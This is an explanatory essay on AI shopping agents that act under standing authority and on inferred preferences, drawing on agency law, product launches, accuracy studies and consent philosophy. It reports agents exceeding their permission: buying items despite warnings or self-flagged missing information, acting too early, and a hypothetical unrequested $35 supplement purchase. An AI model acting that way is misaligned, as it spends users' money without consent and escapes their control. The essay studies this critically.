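# Standing authority for AI agents that act on inferred preferences

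## What is standing authority, and why do inferred preferences make it harder?

Standing authority is permission that a person gives once to cover later acts, without approving each one. For example, a householder might tell a gardener to keep the hedge below two metres, or a firm might let its office manager reorder paper. The gardener or manager then decides when to act and settles the details, and whoever gave the permission may not hear of a particular act until the bill comes.

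People now give such permissions to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as booking a table or buying a ticket, rather than only giving answers. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood call agents that can spend money or enter into contracts "transactional agents." They describe these agents as having access to outside services such as payment processors, a memory that carries the user's preferences from one session to the next, and some way of learning from past decisions. The memory causes most of the difficulty because it gives the agent material for inferred preferences, which are wants that the agent predicts from data about a person and that the person has not stated. When the agent buys something based on such a prediction, it may be unclear whether the permission covered the purchase or whether the agent should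 have asked for fresh consent, meaning a new and specific yes before the act.

These purchases involve at least three parties: the user, for whom the agent acts; the provider, which builds or runs the agent; and the merchant, which sells the product. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, calls the user the principal and the merchant a third party. One company can be both merchant and provider. Amazon, for example, is a merchant that also provides "Buy For Me", which sends the user's payment and delivery details to other sellers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*.

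A one-off instruction ("order this bag") leaves little to interpret, because the user has seen the product and the price and decides at nearly the moment when the agent acts. With a standing instruction ("order a bag whenever we run out"), the user approves a class of purchases before anyone knows the future price or whether the shop will still stock the product. OpenAI's ChatGPT already accepts both kinds of instruction. Its Scheduled Tasks can perform an action once, or repeat it on a schedule or when some event occurs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. When an agent acts on an inferred preference, the user hasn't made a decision about the purchase or any class of purchases that plainly includes it, so the agent relies on its own prediction instead.

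Even a simple standing instruction requires the agent to estimate when the bag will be empty, so inference itself cannot be the problem. It matters more whether the agent is inferring how to satisfy a want the user has expressed or inferring that the user has the want at all. Many real purchases fall between the two.

### The dog food order

Suppose a user tells an agent: "Keep ordering dog food when it runs low, up to $80 a month." Those words fix a product, a trigger and a monthly ceiling, and "keep" makes the permission last until the user withdraws it. They leave out the brand, the seller, the size of the bag and what counts as low. Over the following months the agent does four things:

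(a) It reorders early, because it expects a shortage.

(b) It substitutes another brand for the usual one.

(c) It accepts the seller's offer of a subscription.

(d) It adds a $35 joint supplement, because the user's searches suggest that the dog limps.

The early order departs only from the user's trigger, "when it runs low." Presumably the user chose that trigger so the dog would never go without food. The forecast is mostly about the supply of dog food, and the agent may well have better information about that than the user. If the forecast is wrong, the user gets a bag too soon and has less money this month. Still, the user may have had another reason for the trigger, such as a flat with no room for a second bag.

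The literal instruction allows substitution, since the other brand is also dog food. But the user has bought the same brand every time, which gives "dog food" a narrower meaning, and the agent can't tell how much narrower from the orders alone. Someone who has bought one brand for three years may be loyal to it, have a dog with an allergy, or never have thought about it, and the purchase records would look the same. So the agent has to predict something about the user, whereas the early order mainly required a prediction about the market.

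The subscription is a different kind of commitment from the one the user asked for, even though it may supply the same food at a lower price, well under $80. The user wanted food bought when it ran low, but under the subscription the merchant ships on a schedule and the charges recur until somebody cancels. Lawyers call such a term a negative option, because the customer's silence counts as agreement to pay. The user authorized the agent to buy food and never mentioned contracts that continue after the agent stops working or the dog dies.

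A joint supplement is outside the subject of the instruction to "keep ordering dog food." To buy it, the agent has to guess that the searches were about this dog and not a neighbour's, that a supplement might help this kind of limp, that the user would rather buy a product than see a vet, and that the user wants it now, at this price. If, for illustration, each guess has a 90 percent chance of being right when the earlier ones are, all four will be right about 66 percent of the time. The spending ceiling does not help much either, since in a month when the food costs $45, the supplement brings the total to exactly $80, which the ceiling allows. A ceiling limits how much money a wrong guess can cost, but it does not help the agent tell which guesses the user would welcome.

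How far a purchase departs from the user's words is also a poor measure of its harm. An owner whose dog has an allergy would mind the new brand far more than the subscription, and an owner who had been meaning to buy a joint supplement might be delighted with the last purchase and annoyed by the first. Whether the user has to pay for each of the four purchases is a legal question, and courts have dealt with such questions longest under agency law.

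### Why agency law, if software is not an agent

The software in this example is not an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, published the standard summary of US agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, in 2006. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* quotes its position that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program has no legal capacity to hold rights or owe duties. On this view, the dog food agent is roughly equivalent to a web browser, and an order placed through it is the user's order.

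A recent appeals ruling relied on the same idea. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser assistant that shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon sued under the federal anti-hacking statute. As Wu recounts, a district court barred the assistant from Amazon in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court vacated that order in August. The appeals judges reasoned that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. But their reasoning depended on the assistant working through the browser on the user's own machine, and they left open whether the result would change if a provider had more control over an agent. The ruling also concerned access to a computer system, not who must pay for an unwanted purchase.

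Wu argues that the provider, rather than the program, can hold delegated authority and exceed it. Stern and Greenwood reach a similar but more cautious conclusion. They say that a provider operating a transactional agent for a customer may legally be that customer's agent, and that a court would look at the terms the customer accepted and how the customer set up the software. If the provider is a legal agent, it owes the customer a fiduciary duty, which means it must act in the customer's best interests within the relationship. Some providers may therefore prefer to write their terms so that they count as independent contractors. Stern and Greenwood also see a commercial reason to accept part of the duty, since customers might trust such a provider more.

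The statutes on electronic contracts remove one obstacle but do not settle the matter. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, or UETA, is a model law that 49 US states have adopted. Its term "electronic agent" covers any program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual". The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this definition is broad enough to cover both automated supply ordering and the newest AI agents. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or read the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one. So nobody can get out of the dog food order merely by showing that a machine placed it.

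The federal counterpart, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN), contains a similar rule. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN leaves other law to determine when an action is attributable. The statutes thus allow a contract that no human reviewed, but they don't settle whether a particular user authorized a particular purchase.

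UETA lets individuals avoid some transactions that result from an error they make in dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a seller's website. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the rule more broadly, as letting individuals avoid an agent's transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and adds that companies cannot contract around it. But the wording does not clearly cover a user whose own agent misjudged what the user wanted, as in the joint supplement case, where nobody mistyped anything.

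Agency law at least addresses the right problem, because human agents have always had to act on guesses. Stern and Greenwood give the example of a manager who curates a whiskey bar's menu and decides in January to buy supplies for alcohol-free cocktails. Nobody told the manager to do this, but the authority is implied. Lawyers would call this actual authority, which rests on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to have conveyed. They distinguish it from apparent authority, which rests on what a third party reasonably believes because of the principal's own words or conduct.

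Agency law fits AI agents imperfectly because actual authority depends on an agent's reasonable understanding, and if the program is only an instrument, it has no understanding to examine. A court would have to examine the provider's understanding, though none of the provider's employees saw the instruction, or ask how a sensible person in the program's place would have understood it. Consumer protection law has a related problem. In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher observe that rules on false advertising and disclosure assume a person is deliberating at some point in the transaction, but nobody is when an agent switches its user's car insurer overnight.

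### What Dots and Muse do without asking

Two large companies began to offer agents of this kind in September 2026. According to Meta (2026), its agent Muse runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, remembers what matters to a person, and can make suggestions unprompted and act on details the person mentioned only once. For example, it can turn a recipe video someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Saving a video is weak evidence that someone wants to cook the dish, but they can easily ignore the list. Muse checks with the person before taking what Meta calls sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A second program, the Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet and asks the person for permission when needed. Users can see a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

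OpenAI's Dots, launched on 29 September, likewise have their own cloud computers. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as always-on agents that "take on ongoing responsibility". Users give them goals and define what they may do alone, which is standing authority even though OpenAI doesn't call it that. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a dot can suggest next steps or complete them. It asks for approval before sensitive actions. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise of finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask". While the user is away, a dot looks through the connected apps with read-only tools. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he had approved it. The dot inferred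 that he would want the invoice and prepared it unasked, but it got his fresh consent before sending it, the only step that affected somebody else.

Meta's advertising shows the same division of labour. A sample message in The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reads, "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?"

OpenAI's rule for payments is strict. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay, came out in the US on 13 November for Pro subscribers and on 2 December for those on the cheaper Plus plan, as Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. According to the company's release notes, *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. A dot paying through Wallet therefore could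 not complete any of the four dog food purchases alone. But a user who glanced at the screen might still miss the subscription, because OpenAI does not list renewal terms among the details to review.

Neither company's approval step looks permanent. Muse users can already adjust how proactive the agent is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the aim is for agents to have more control over purchases in time. Jack Forestell, an executive at the card network Visa, told Ortutay and Sweet (2026) that most transactions will at first send the user a notification to approve, but that after a thousand approvals the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" A user who says yes has not named a product, merchant or limit, so the agent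 has to infer what the user meant to allow from the thousand earlier purchases.

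## How do agents infer what people want, and how often are they right?

Retailers tried to predict purchases long before AI agents could make them. In December 2013 Amazon obtained a US patent on "anticipatory package shipping", which means sending a parcel towards an area where somebody will probably order the item and adding the exact address on the way. If no order came, Amazon could redirect the parcel, offer a discount, or let a likely customer keep it as a gift. Amazon would have paid for its own wrong predictions, whereas an agent that holds the user's payment card spends the user's money, so the user has more reason to care how often it is right.

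### From a search history to a purchase

To infer whether the owner in the dog food example wants the joint supplement, the agent starts with signals, meaning whatever data it has about the user. Past purchases are the obvious ones, but an agent with access to a phone has many more. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) describes a simulated phone for testing agents that act unprompted. The agent receives a record of the user's recent actions, along with new emails, messages and calendar events. The dog's owner might have left three years of food orders, a week of searches about limping, and a vet's appointment on Thursday. The searches suggest that the owner wants to do something about the limp, but the appointment suggests that they are already doing it and would rather hear from the vet first.

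A model then uses the signals to predict what the user wants. One established method, collaborative filtering, finds people whose past choices resemble the user's and assumes that their next choices will be similar too. If most owners with a similar order history went on to buy a joint supplement, the system predicts that this owner will want one. The method needs no information about what a joint supplement is, but it can't predict who will want a new product, because no one has chosen it yet. A language model can make predictions about a new product because it works from written descriptions of the product and the user. However, it tends to fill gaps in the user's history with what people in general want.

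*Anticipate and Learn* (2026) describes the later steps for an assistant called ProAct, which works during the idle time between a user's messages. Its memory holds a user profile, separate facts, and summaries of past conversations. ProAct uses these to generate a short list of things the user may need next, then scores them and prepares material for the ones that seem worth the effort. A final rule determines whether it delivers the result at once, queues it, or stores it without notifying the user. ProAct only prepares information, but a shopping agent could follow the same steps and then place an order.

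Before an agent acts, its designer has to choose how confident it must be. Suppose that a wanted jar of supplement, arriving unasked, saves the owner $5 worth of trouble, and that an unwanted jar costs $10 to send back. If p is the probability that the owner wants it, buying beats doing nothing when 5p > 10(1 − p), which means p above 67 percent. If the shop refuses returns and the owner loses the full $35, p has to exceed 87.5 percent. (Asking first is another possibility, with costs of its own.)

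The calculation works only if the confidence scores are well calibrated, meaning that predictions marked 90 percent certain are right about 90 percent of the time. If they are right only 70 percent of the time, the agent will still buy the non-returnable jar, and the owner will lose $7 on average.

### Predicting permissions

The most complete test of this process concerned personal data rather than purchases. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share a piece of information with a tool, such as passport details with a travel booking service. They could answer "always" or "never", or allow or refuse the request once and have the assistant ask again next time.

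The researchers then built a system to predict the answers. A collaborative filter trained on everyone's decisions produced recommendations for each person. The researchers gave the high-confidence recommendations to a language model as written examples, along with the person's own earlier decisions, age, education and attitude to privacy. The language model returned a yes or no and a confidence score.

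The system predicted people's decisions correctly 85.1 percent of the time. When the researchers accepted only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.91, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but those predictions covered just 25.9 percent of requests, and the user would still have to answer the rest. Accuracy was 66.9 percent for people with no recorded decisions and 77.7 percent once the system had their decisions on one to four queries. About 69 percent of the decisions in the test data were approvals, so always answering yes would have scored higher than 66.9 percent, although it would also have shared everything that people wanted to withhold.

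Wu and colleagues also scored the system only on "always" and "never" answers, so the 85.1 percent covers only requests on which people already had a settled view. On average, those answers made up less than half of what participants chose. The rest were the hard cases, in which people wanted the assistant to ask again.

Accuracy varied widely between users. The system made no mistakes for 12.7 percent of them, but it was right only 49 percent of the time for one participant, who shared freely in travel and health and mostly refused in shopping and finance. For payment details, which a shopping agent needs most, accuracy fell to 59.1 percent. Most of those errors were refusals of requests that the user would have allowed. Such errors are safer than wrongly allowing a request, but they would frustrate people using the agent to shop.

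### Digital twins

A more ambitious approach models the whole person with a digital twin, a language model that receives a large amount of information about one individual and answers new questions as that individual would.

Early results looked good. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarizes a test of twins built from interviews. Each twin was scored relative to how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later, so 1.0 means the twin matched the person's own consistency. The twins scored 0.83 on a general social survey but only 0.66 on economic games, which are probably closer to spending decisions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which used over 500 answers from each of more than 2,000 people, reported 71.72 percent accuracy, which was 87.67 percent of the participants' own consistency.

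But most people give fairly typical answers to most questions, so a model can score well by predicting what a typical person would say. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested for this by inviting the *Twin-2K-500* participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's, relative to the range of possible answers. Twins built from all of a participant's earlier answers scored 0.748, twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and region, scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of extra answers about personality, reasoning and economic preferences improved accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

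The extra data slightly improved the twins' ability to rank people relative to one another. The correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.145 with demographics alone. The twins' answers also varied too little, and on average they were closer to the language model's default answers than to those of the people they were meant to copy. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem.

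Later work supports this. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins can reproduce average effects while providing little information about which individuals differ from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality questionnaires, with GPT-4 as a partial exception. An agent built on such a twin could infer that owners of limping dogs generally want to help them, but it would have much less information about whether a particular owner buys supplements.

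Shopping has an advantage over opinion surveys because people buy many of the same things repeatedly, but language models are not obviously the right tool for predicting those purchases. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) tested them on predicting which products customers would buy again in their next order. Specialized models trained on purchase records did best on all three datasets. On two of the three, the language models generally did worse than a simple count of how often the customer had bought each item. In the Instacart grocery data, customers bought only 24 to 30 percent of the products that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked highest, depending on the length of the list. A cautious agent would not buy everything on such a list. Still, for routine purchases such as dog food, a count of past orders may be more useful than a model of the customer's personality.

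### What happens when agents act

In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models in invented everyday situations where nobody had asked for help. The agents could search email, calendar, chat and wallet apps, and the annotators accepted inaction when there was no good reason to act. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.88 percent of the time. Acting too early or going too far accounted for 61.2 percent of the rejected responses. Restraint was one difference between the models. The top two held back about 30 percent of the time, and seven of the other eight did so 5 percent of the time or less. More than two thirds of all responses merely drew the user's attention to something, so most of these mistakes would have caused only brief annoyance, whereas the same mistake in a purchase would cost the user money.

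*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested sixteen models on making purchases. The prompt delegated the purchase to the agent and discouraged it from checking with the user. Even when the product description included a warning that the item was a poor match for the user's taste, the models bought it in 89 percent of cases. In other cases, the product information was missing or contradictory on the user's main concern, such as whether a shoe was wide enough. In 60 percent of the purchases they made anyway, the models had themselves marked that information as inadequate, so recognizing the problem did not stop them. By contrast, the models almost never bought an item when its price exceeded a stated spending limit.

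In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their real belongings. Each person had a $100 budget and an interview of less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without consulting anybody. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent of those asked said they would pay for such a service. However, the participants were volunteers from an AI company, and their satisfaction doesn't establish that the agents inferred their preferences accurately. One agent bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned. In a post quoted in ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, Anthropic said the purchase was based on an "offhand mention of an interest in skiing". The agent had predicted the man's taste almost perfectly, but the purchase was useless because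 he didn't want a second snowboard.

### Twenty purchases a month

None of these studies gives an accuracy rate for unprompted purchases in ordinary life. Suppose users want 95 percent of the things an agent buys unprompted, which is slightly better than the permission system's accuracy on the quarter of requests where its confidence was highest. If the agent makes 20 such purchases a month, an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 will be unwanted, or twelve a year. The chance of at least one unwanted purchase in a given month is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

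| Share of purchases the user wants | Expected unwanted purchases per month | Chance of at least one in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3 | 96% |
| 95% | 1 | 64% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.7% | 0.06 | 6% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent, but they often won't be. An agent that wrongly concludes that the user's dog has arthritis may buy a supplement, a ramp and a heated bed. Linked errors like these leave the yearly total unchanged but cluster the unwanted purchases, so the user gets more months with none and a few with several.

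A bigger problem with putting a test's "95 percent accurate" into this table is that accuracy usually counts correct decisions not to buy as well. If an agent considers 1,000 products in a month, of which the user wants 20, and judges 95 percent of both the wanted and the unwanted products correctly, it buys 19 wanted products and 49 of the 980 unwanted ones. The user wants only 28 percent of what it buys. Because people don't want most of what is for sale, an agent that looks for things to buy needs a far lower error rate than one that reorders a few familiar items.

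### Where predictions fail

New kinds of purchase are hard to predict because the user's history contains little evidence about them. Shimizu and colleagues found that 30 to 40 of a person's own judgments were enough to predict, with a median accuracy of 79 percent, which other purchases that person would let an agent make alone. But for the one person who judged every case, models trained on clothing decisions and tested on hotel bookings, or the reverse, were 31 to 32 percent accurate, compared with 83 to 91 percent when trained and tested in the same area. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built models of people from their survey answers before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. The models did worst on subjective questions and rare responses. An owner's first joint supplement is a new kind of purchase,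 and possibly an unusual one.

Changed circumstances cause a different kind of error, because a long history can make an agent more confident when it should be less confident. If a dog has eaten chicken-based food for three years and the vet diagnoses a chicken allergy on Thursday, the order history still supports buying chicken on Friday as strongly as ever. The agent will stay confident unless it has access to the vet's message and connects it to the food order.

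Other predictions correctly identify what the user would do but are still a wrong guide to what to buy. Say the owner gives in every Friday and buys the dog cheese treats, though the vet has told them to stop and they keep meaning to. An agent that orders the treats on Friday has predicted the owner's behaviour correctly, but it has also removed the moment in the shop when the owner might have resisted. Purchase records include choices that people regret or made without much thought. Permission records have the same flaw. When participants in the study by Wu and colleagues wrongly believed that a tool needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78 percent of the time. A system that learns from such answers learns the mistakes too.

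Merchants can also influence the choice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop with eight products per page and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and labels. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. "Sponsored" labels slightly reduced selection.

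Sellers could also adapt to the agents. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite a product's description, three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the best one raised the product's share of purchases by 23.6 percentage points. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also found that prices, ratings and psychological nudges shifted agents' choices substantially. Both studies date from 2025, and the size of the effects has probably changed since. Allouah and colleagues saw one model switch from preferring products in the bottom row to preferring those in the top row after a routine update. An agent that substitutes another brand of dog food could therefore choose a different brand because the shop rearranged its page or the provider updated the model, even if the user's preferences hadn't changed.

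### When nobody sends the jar back

To learn from their mistakes, agents need a way to detect them. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes an agent that observes the user's screen and predicts when help would be welcome. If the user's later behaviour shows that a prediction was wrong, a language model rewrites the agent's account of what the user was doing. The model is instructed to treat the label derived from the behaviour as authoritative, and the new account may go into long-term memory. This is a sensible way to correct errors when behaviour clearly shows what the user wanted, but the most common behaviour after a purchase is to do nothing, which doesn't clearly show whether the user wanted the purchase.

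An agent that records every unreturned purchase as liked can overestimate its accuracy, because people sometimes keep things they don't want. Return postage may be too expensive, the return period may have passed, the product may be partly used, or they may never have noticed the charge. Suppose an agent makes 20 purchases in a month, 80 percent of them wanted, and users return 30 percent of unwanted purchases. On average, 1.2 of the four unwanted items go back, so the agent's log shows a success rate of 94 percent. A designer who relied on that log might let the agent buy more freely.

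The agent also overestimates how much it has learned about the particular product. Suppose it was 60 percent sure that the owner wanted the joint supplement, and the owner keeps the jar. If owners always keep wanted jars and keep 70 percent of unwanted ones, the probability should rise to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7), or about 68 percent. An agent that logs the jar as liked treats the probability as 100 percent. The agent's own purchase is then part of the order history, which makes it more likely to order another joint supplement the next month. With collaborative filtering, the error can spread to other people, because the system counts this owner as having chosen the supplement and recommends it to owners with similar histories.

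Merchants' influence can enter the record in the same way. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which many more people chose sponsored eBooks when an AI assistant actively promoted them than when they appeared through ordinary search placement. An agent that later treated those purchases as evidence of taste would be learning partly from the advertising.

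Asking users whether they are happy would catch some errors, but not all. In a parallel part of Project Deal, Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model, which got them worse prices. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, and of 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. Keeping an unwanted item can also legally count as approving the purchase. When using purchases to learn preferences, a designer could at least record which ones the agent initiated and treat an unreturned item as weak evidence that the owner wanted it until the owner buys it again without help.

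## Can a prediction of what someone wants count as permission?

Suppose the agent in the dog food example is right that the owner wants a joint supplement this week at $35. It has still spent the owner's money on something the owner never agreed to buy, and philosophers disagree about whether a correct prediction can make up for that.

Wanting something, being disposed to agree to it and agreeing to it often go together, but not always. An owner who wants the supplement may still refuse it because money is short until Friday. Another owner may not care about it but would say yes to stop being asked. Agreeing is something a person does at a particular time, and it changes what others may do, so the agent has no right to spend the $35 until the owner says yes.

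Whether someone would agree also depends on when and how they are asked. The owner might say yes on Wednesday but no on Thursday, after seeing the vet. They might also say yes to "Shall I get something for the limp?" but no to "Shall I spend $35 on a supplement?" An agent that acts on a predicted yes has to choose which question to predict the answer to, and a provider that earns money from sales has a reason to choose the question that would get a yes.

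Even a reliable prediction that someone would say yes may not count as permission. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) discusses a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which you want to borrow a book from a colleague who is away. He would gladly lend it if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking. If you take it, he has a complaint even though you correctly predicted his answer.

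### What has to happen for someone to consent

Consent gives another person a permission they would otherwise lack. In *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, Keiser (2022) contrasts it with a promise, which obligates the person who makes it. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind, an act of communication, or a combination of the two.

The first view is the most favorable to prediction. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is an attitude that takes effect whether or not the person communicates it. Hurd describes this attitude as an intention that the other person do the thing, Alexander as a decision to waive one's right to complain, and Westen as a kind of acquiescence. If they are right, an agent that correctly detects the attitude has found a permission that already exists. An owner who has been meaning to buy a joint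 supplement, and is happy for the agent to do it, may have this attitude. But an owner who has never heard of joint supplements has not intended the purchase or waived any right to complain about it, so the agent can only forecast an attitude that the owner might form later.

If consent required only a weaker mental state, it would cover more purchases. To keep the argument simple, Keiser uses a toy theory on which people consent to whatever they do not oppose, including things they are indifferent to. On that theory, an owner who is indifferent between the jar and the $35 has already consented to the purchase. That is hard to believe, and Keiser doesn't offer the theory as a serious definition.

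If consent is an act of communication, such as saying yes or signing a form, even a perfect prediction cannot be consent, because the user hasn't communicated anything. *Permissive consent* gives one reason to doubt that consent can happen in the mind alone, which is that consent has to change other people's reasons for acting in an especially robust way. If consent requires both a mental state and an act of communication, a correct prediction shows at most that the user has the mental state.

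Keiser argues that there is no single answer, because attitudes and behaviour can each create permissions, depending on the context. Part of the argument is that if acting against someone's wishes wrongs them, then acting without good evidence of their wishes risks wronging them, and taking that risk can itself be wrong even when it turns out well. A provider that lets its agent buy the jar on a prediction that is only 60 percent likely to be right has therefore treated the owner carelessly, even if the owner is pleased.

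### A contract nobody made

The best-known objection to hypothetical consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, writing in the 1970s about John Rawls. Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that rational people would agree to them in a suitably fair situation. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If someone signs a contract after misjudging their own interests, their signature is still a strong reason to hold them to it. Without a signature, whoever wants to enforce the terms has to defend them on other grounds. Similarly, someone who orders a useless supplement can fairly be told to pay because they ordered it, but an agent cannot rely on that reason when it places an order that the user would have placed but did not.

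Enoch divides the worry about hypothetical consent into two objections. The first is that giving permission is a power, and a power has no effect until somebody uses it. Consent that someone would have given therefore permits nothing, just as water that would have been there under other conditions does nothing for a thirsty person. The second is that hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the reasons behind it. If an unconscious patient would accept a blood transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live is already a reason to treat her.

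Enoch answers the second objection with an analogy from chemistry. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, but some biological explanations depend only on the fact that it dissolves. Similarly, the patient might accept the transfusion because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper, but the doctor may need to know only that she would accept it. Her reasons also need not be reasons for the doctor, who may not care about the paper.

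To answer the first objection, Enoch asks what actual consent is for and whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose. Consent protects autonomy, which Enoch thinks covers two concerns. One, which he calls nonalienation, is that people's lives should fit their deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, or having the final say over certain matters.

Two unconscious patients illustrate the concern with nonalienation. Both would refuse a transfusion if they were awake, one because she is a committed Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles and may wish he weren't. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the second patient but is unsure about the first, because treating her would violate a commitment central to who she is. Her hypothetical refusal therefore matters even though she has not actually refused.

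Enoch illustrates sovereignty with a daughter who refuses to pass her father the salt because she is worried about his health. He understands the risk and asks for the salt anyway. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but the decision is his, and what he would have decided under other conditions doesn't justify her refusal. Here Enoch agrees with Dworkin that hypothetical consent is no consent at all.

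Most shopping is closer to the salt case than to the transfusion case. Few people's identity depends on a brand of dog food, so an unauthorized purchase mainly takes away their control over their own money, which a prediction cannot replace. Some purchases do involve deep commitments, and for those a prediction is most useful as a reason to hold back. Suppose a vegan user asks for "a new collar" and the cheapest one is leather. The agent should predict that the user would object and not buy it, even though the request allows it. If the prediction is wrong, the user can still order the leather collar, whereas a wrong purchase has already spent the money. An agent can therefore be justified in declining a permitted purchase because it predicts the user would object, but predicting that the user would approve doesn't justify exceeding its permission.

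Prediction can also help work out what someone has decided. Enoch gives the example of a composer who seems to have written a wrong note. Correcting it may respect her decision about the music, unless she insists that the note is right. An agent that has to replace a discontinued 12-kilogram bag of dog food with an 11.5-kilogram one is in a similar position because the user did decide to buy dog food, but the user has made no decision about the joint supplement for the agent to interpret.

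### Patients who cannot answer

Medicine has long acted on predicted wishes. When patients can no longer decide for themselves, a surrogate, usually a relative, often has to decide for them. Under the standard of substituted judgement, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. The main alternative is the best-interests standard, under which the surrogate should choose the option that most improves the patient's well-being (*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, 2025).

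*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She depends on artificial feeding and left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. Relatives in this position often guess wrong, and many find the responsibility distressing.

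In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid, the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), they wanted to survey many people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences in various medical situations. A model would then estimate what a particular patient would probably choose. If most young women with S's background would refuse tube feeding in her condition, the model would predict that S would refuse too.

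Critics objected that this was the wrong kind of evidence. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) summarizes their complaint that treatment should reflect the patient's own values, which correlations with race, age or economic status don't reveal. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a personalised predictor, a language model trained further on material about one patient, such as emails, medical records, past treatment decisions and questionnaire answers. It might predict that S would want feeding to continue even if most similar women would not.

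A second objection is that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues call this a double standard. If a relative knows from a recent conversation what the patient wants, doctors would accept the relative's word without checking that the relative understands why. The reply is only partly convincing, because the relative is reporting something the patient said, while a predictor may be estimating a view the patient never expressed.

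The philosopher Jakob Mainz raised a different problem, which applies even to perfect predictions. People can care how others find out what they want, and a patient might object to a system that reads their social media posts. These preferences can change when people learn more. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 percent of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. In response to Mainz, they propose letting people decide in advance whether to use a predictor and which data it may draw on.

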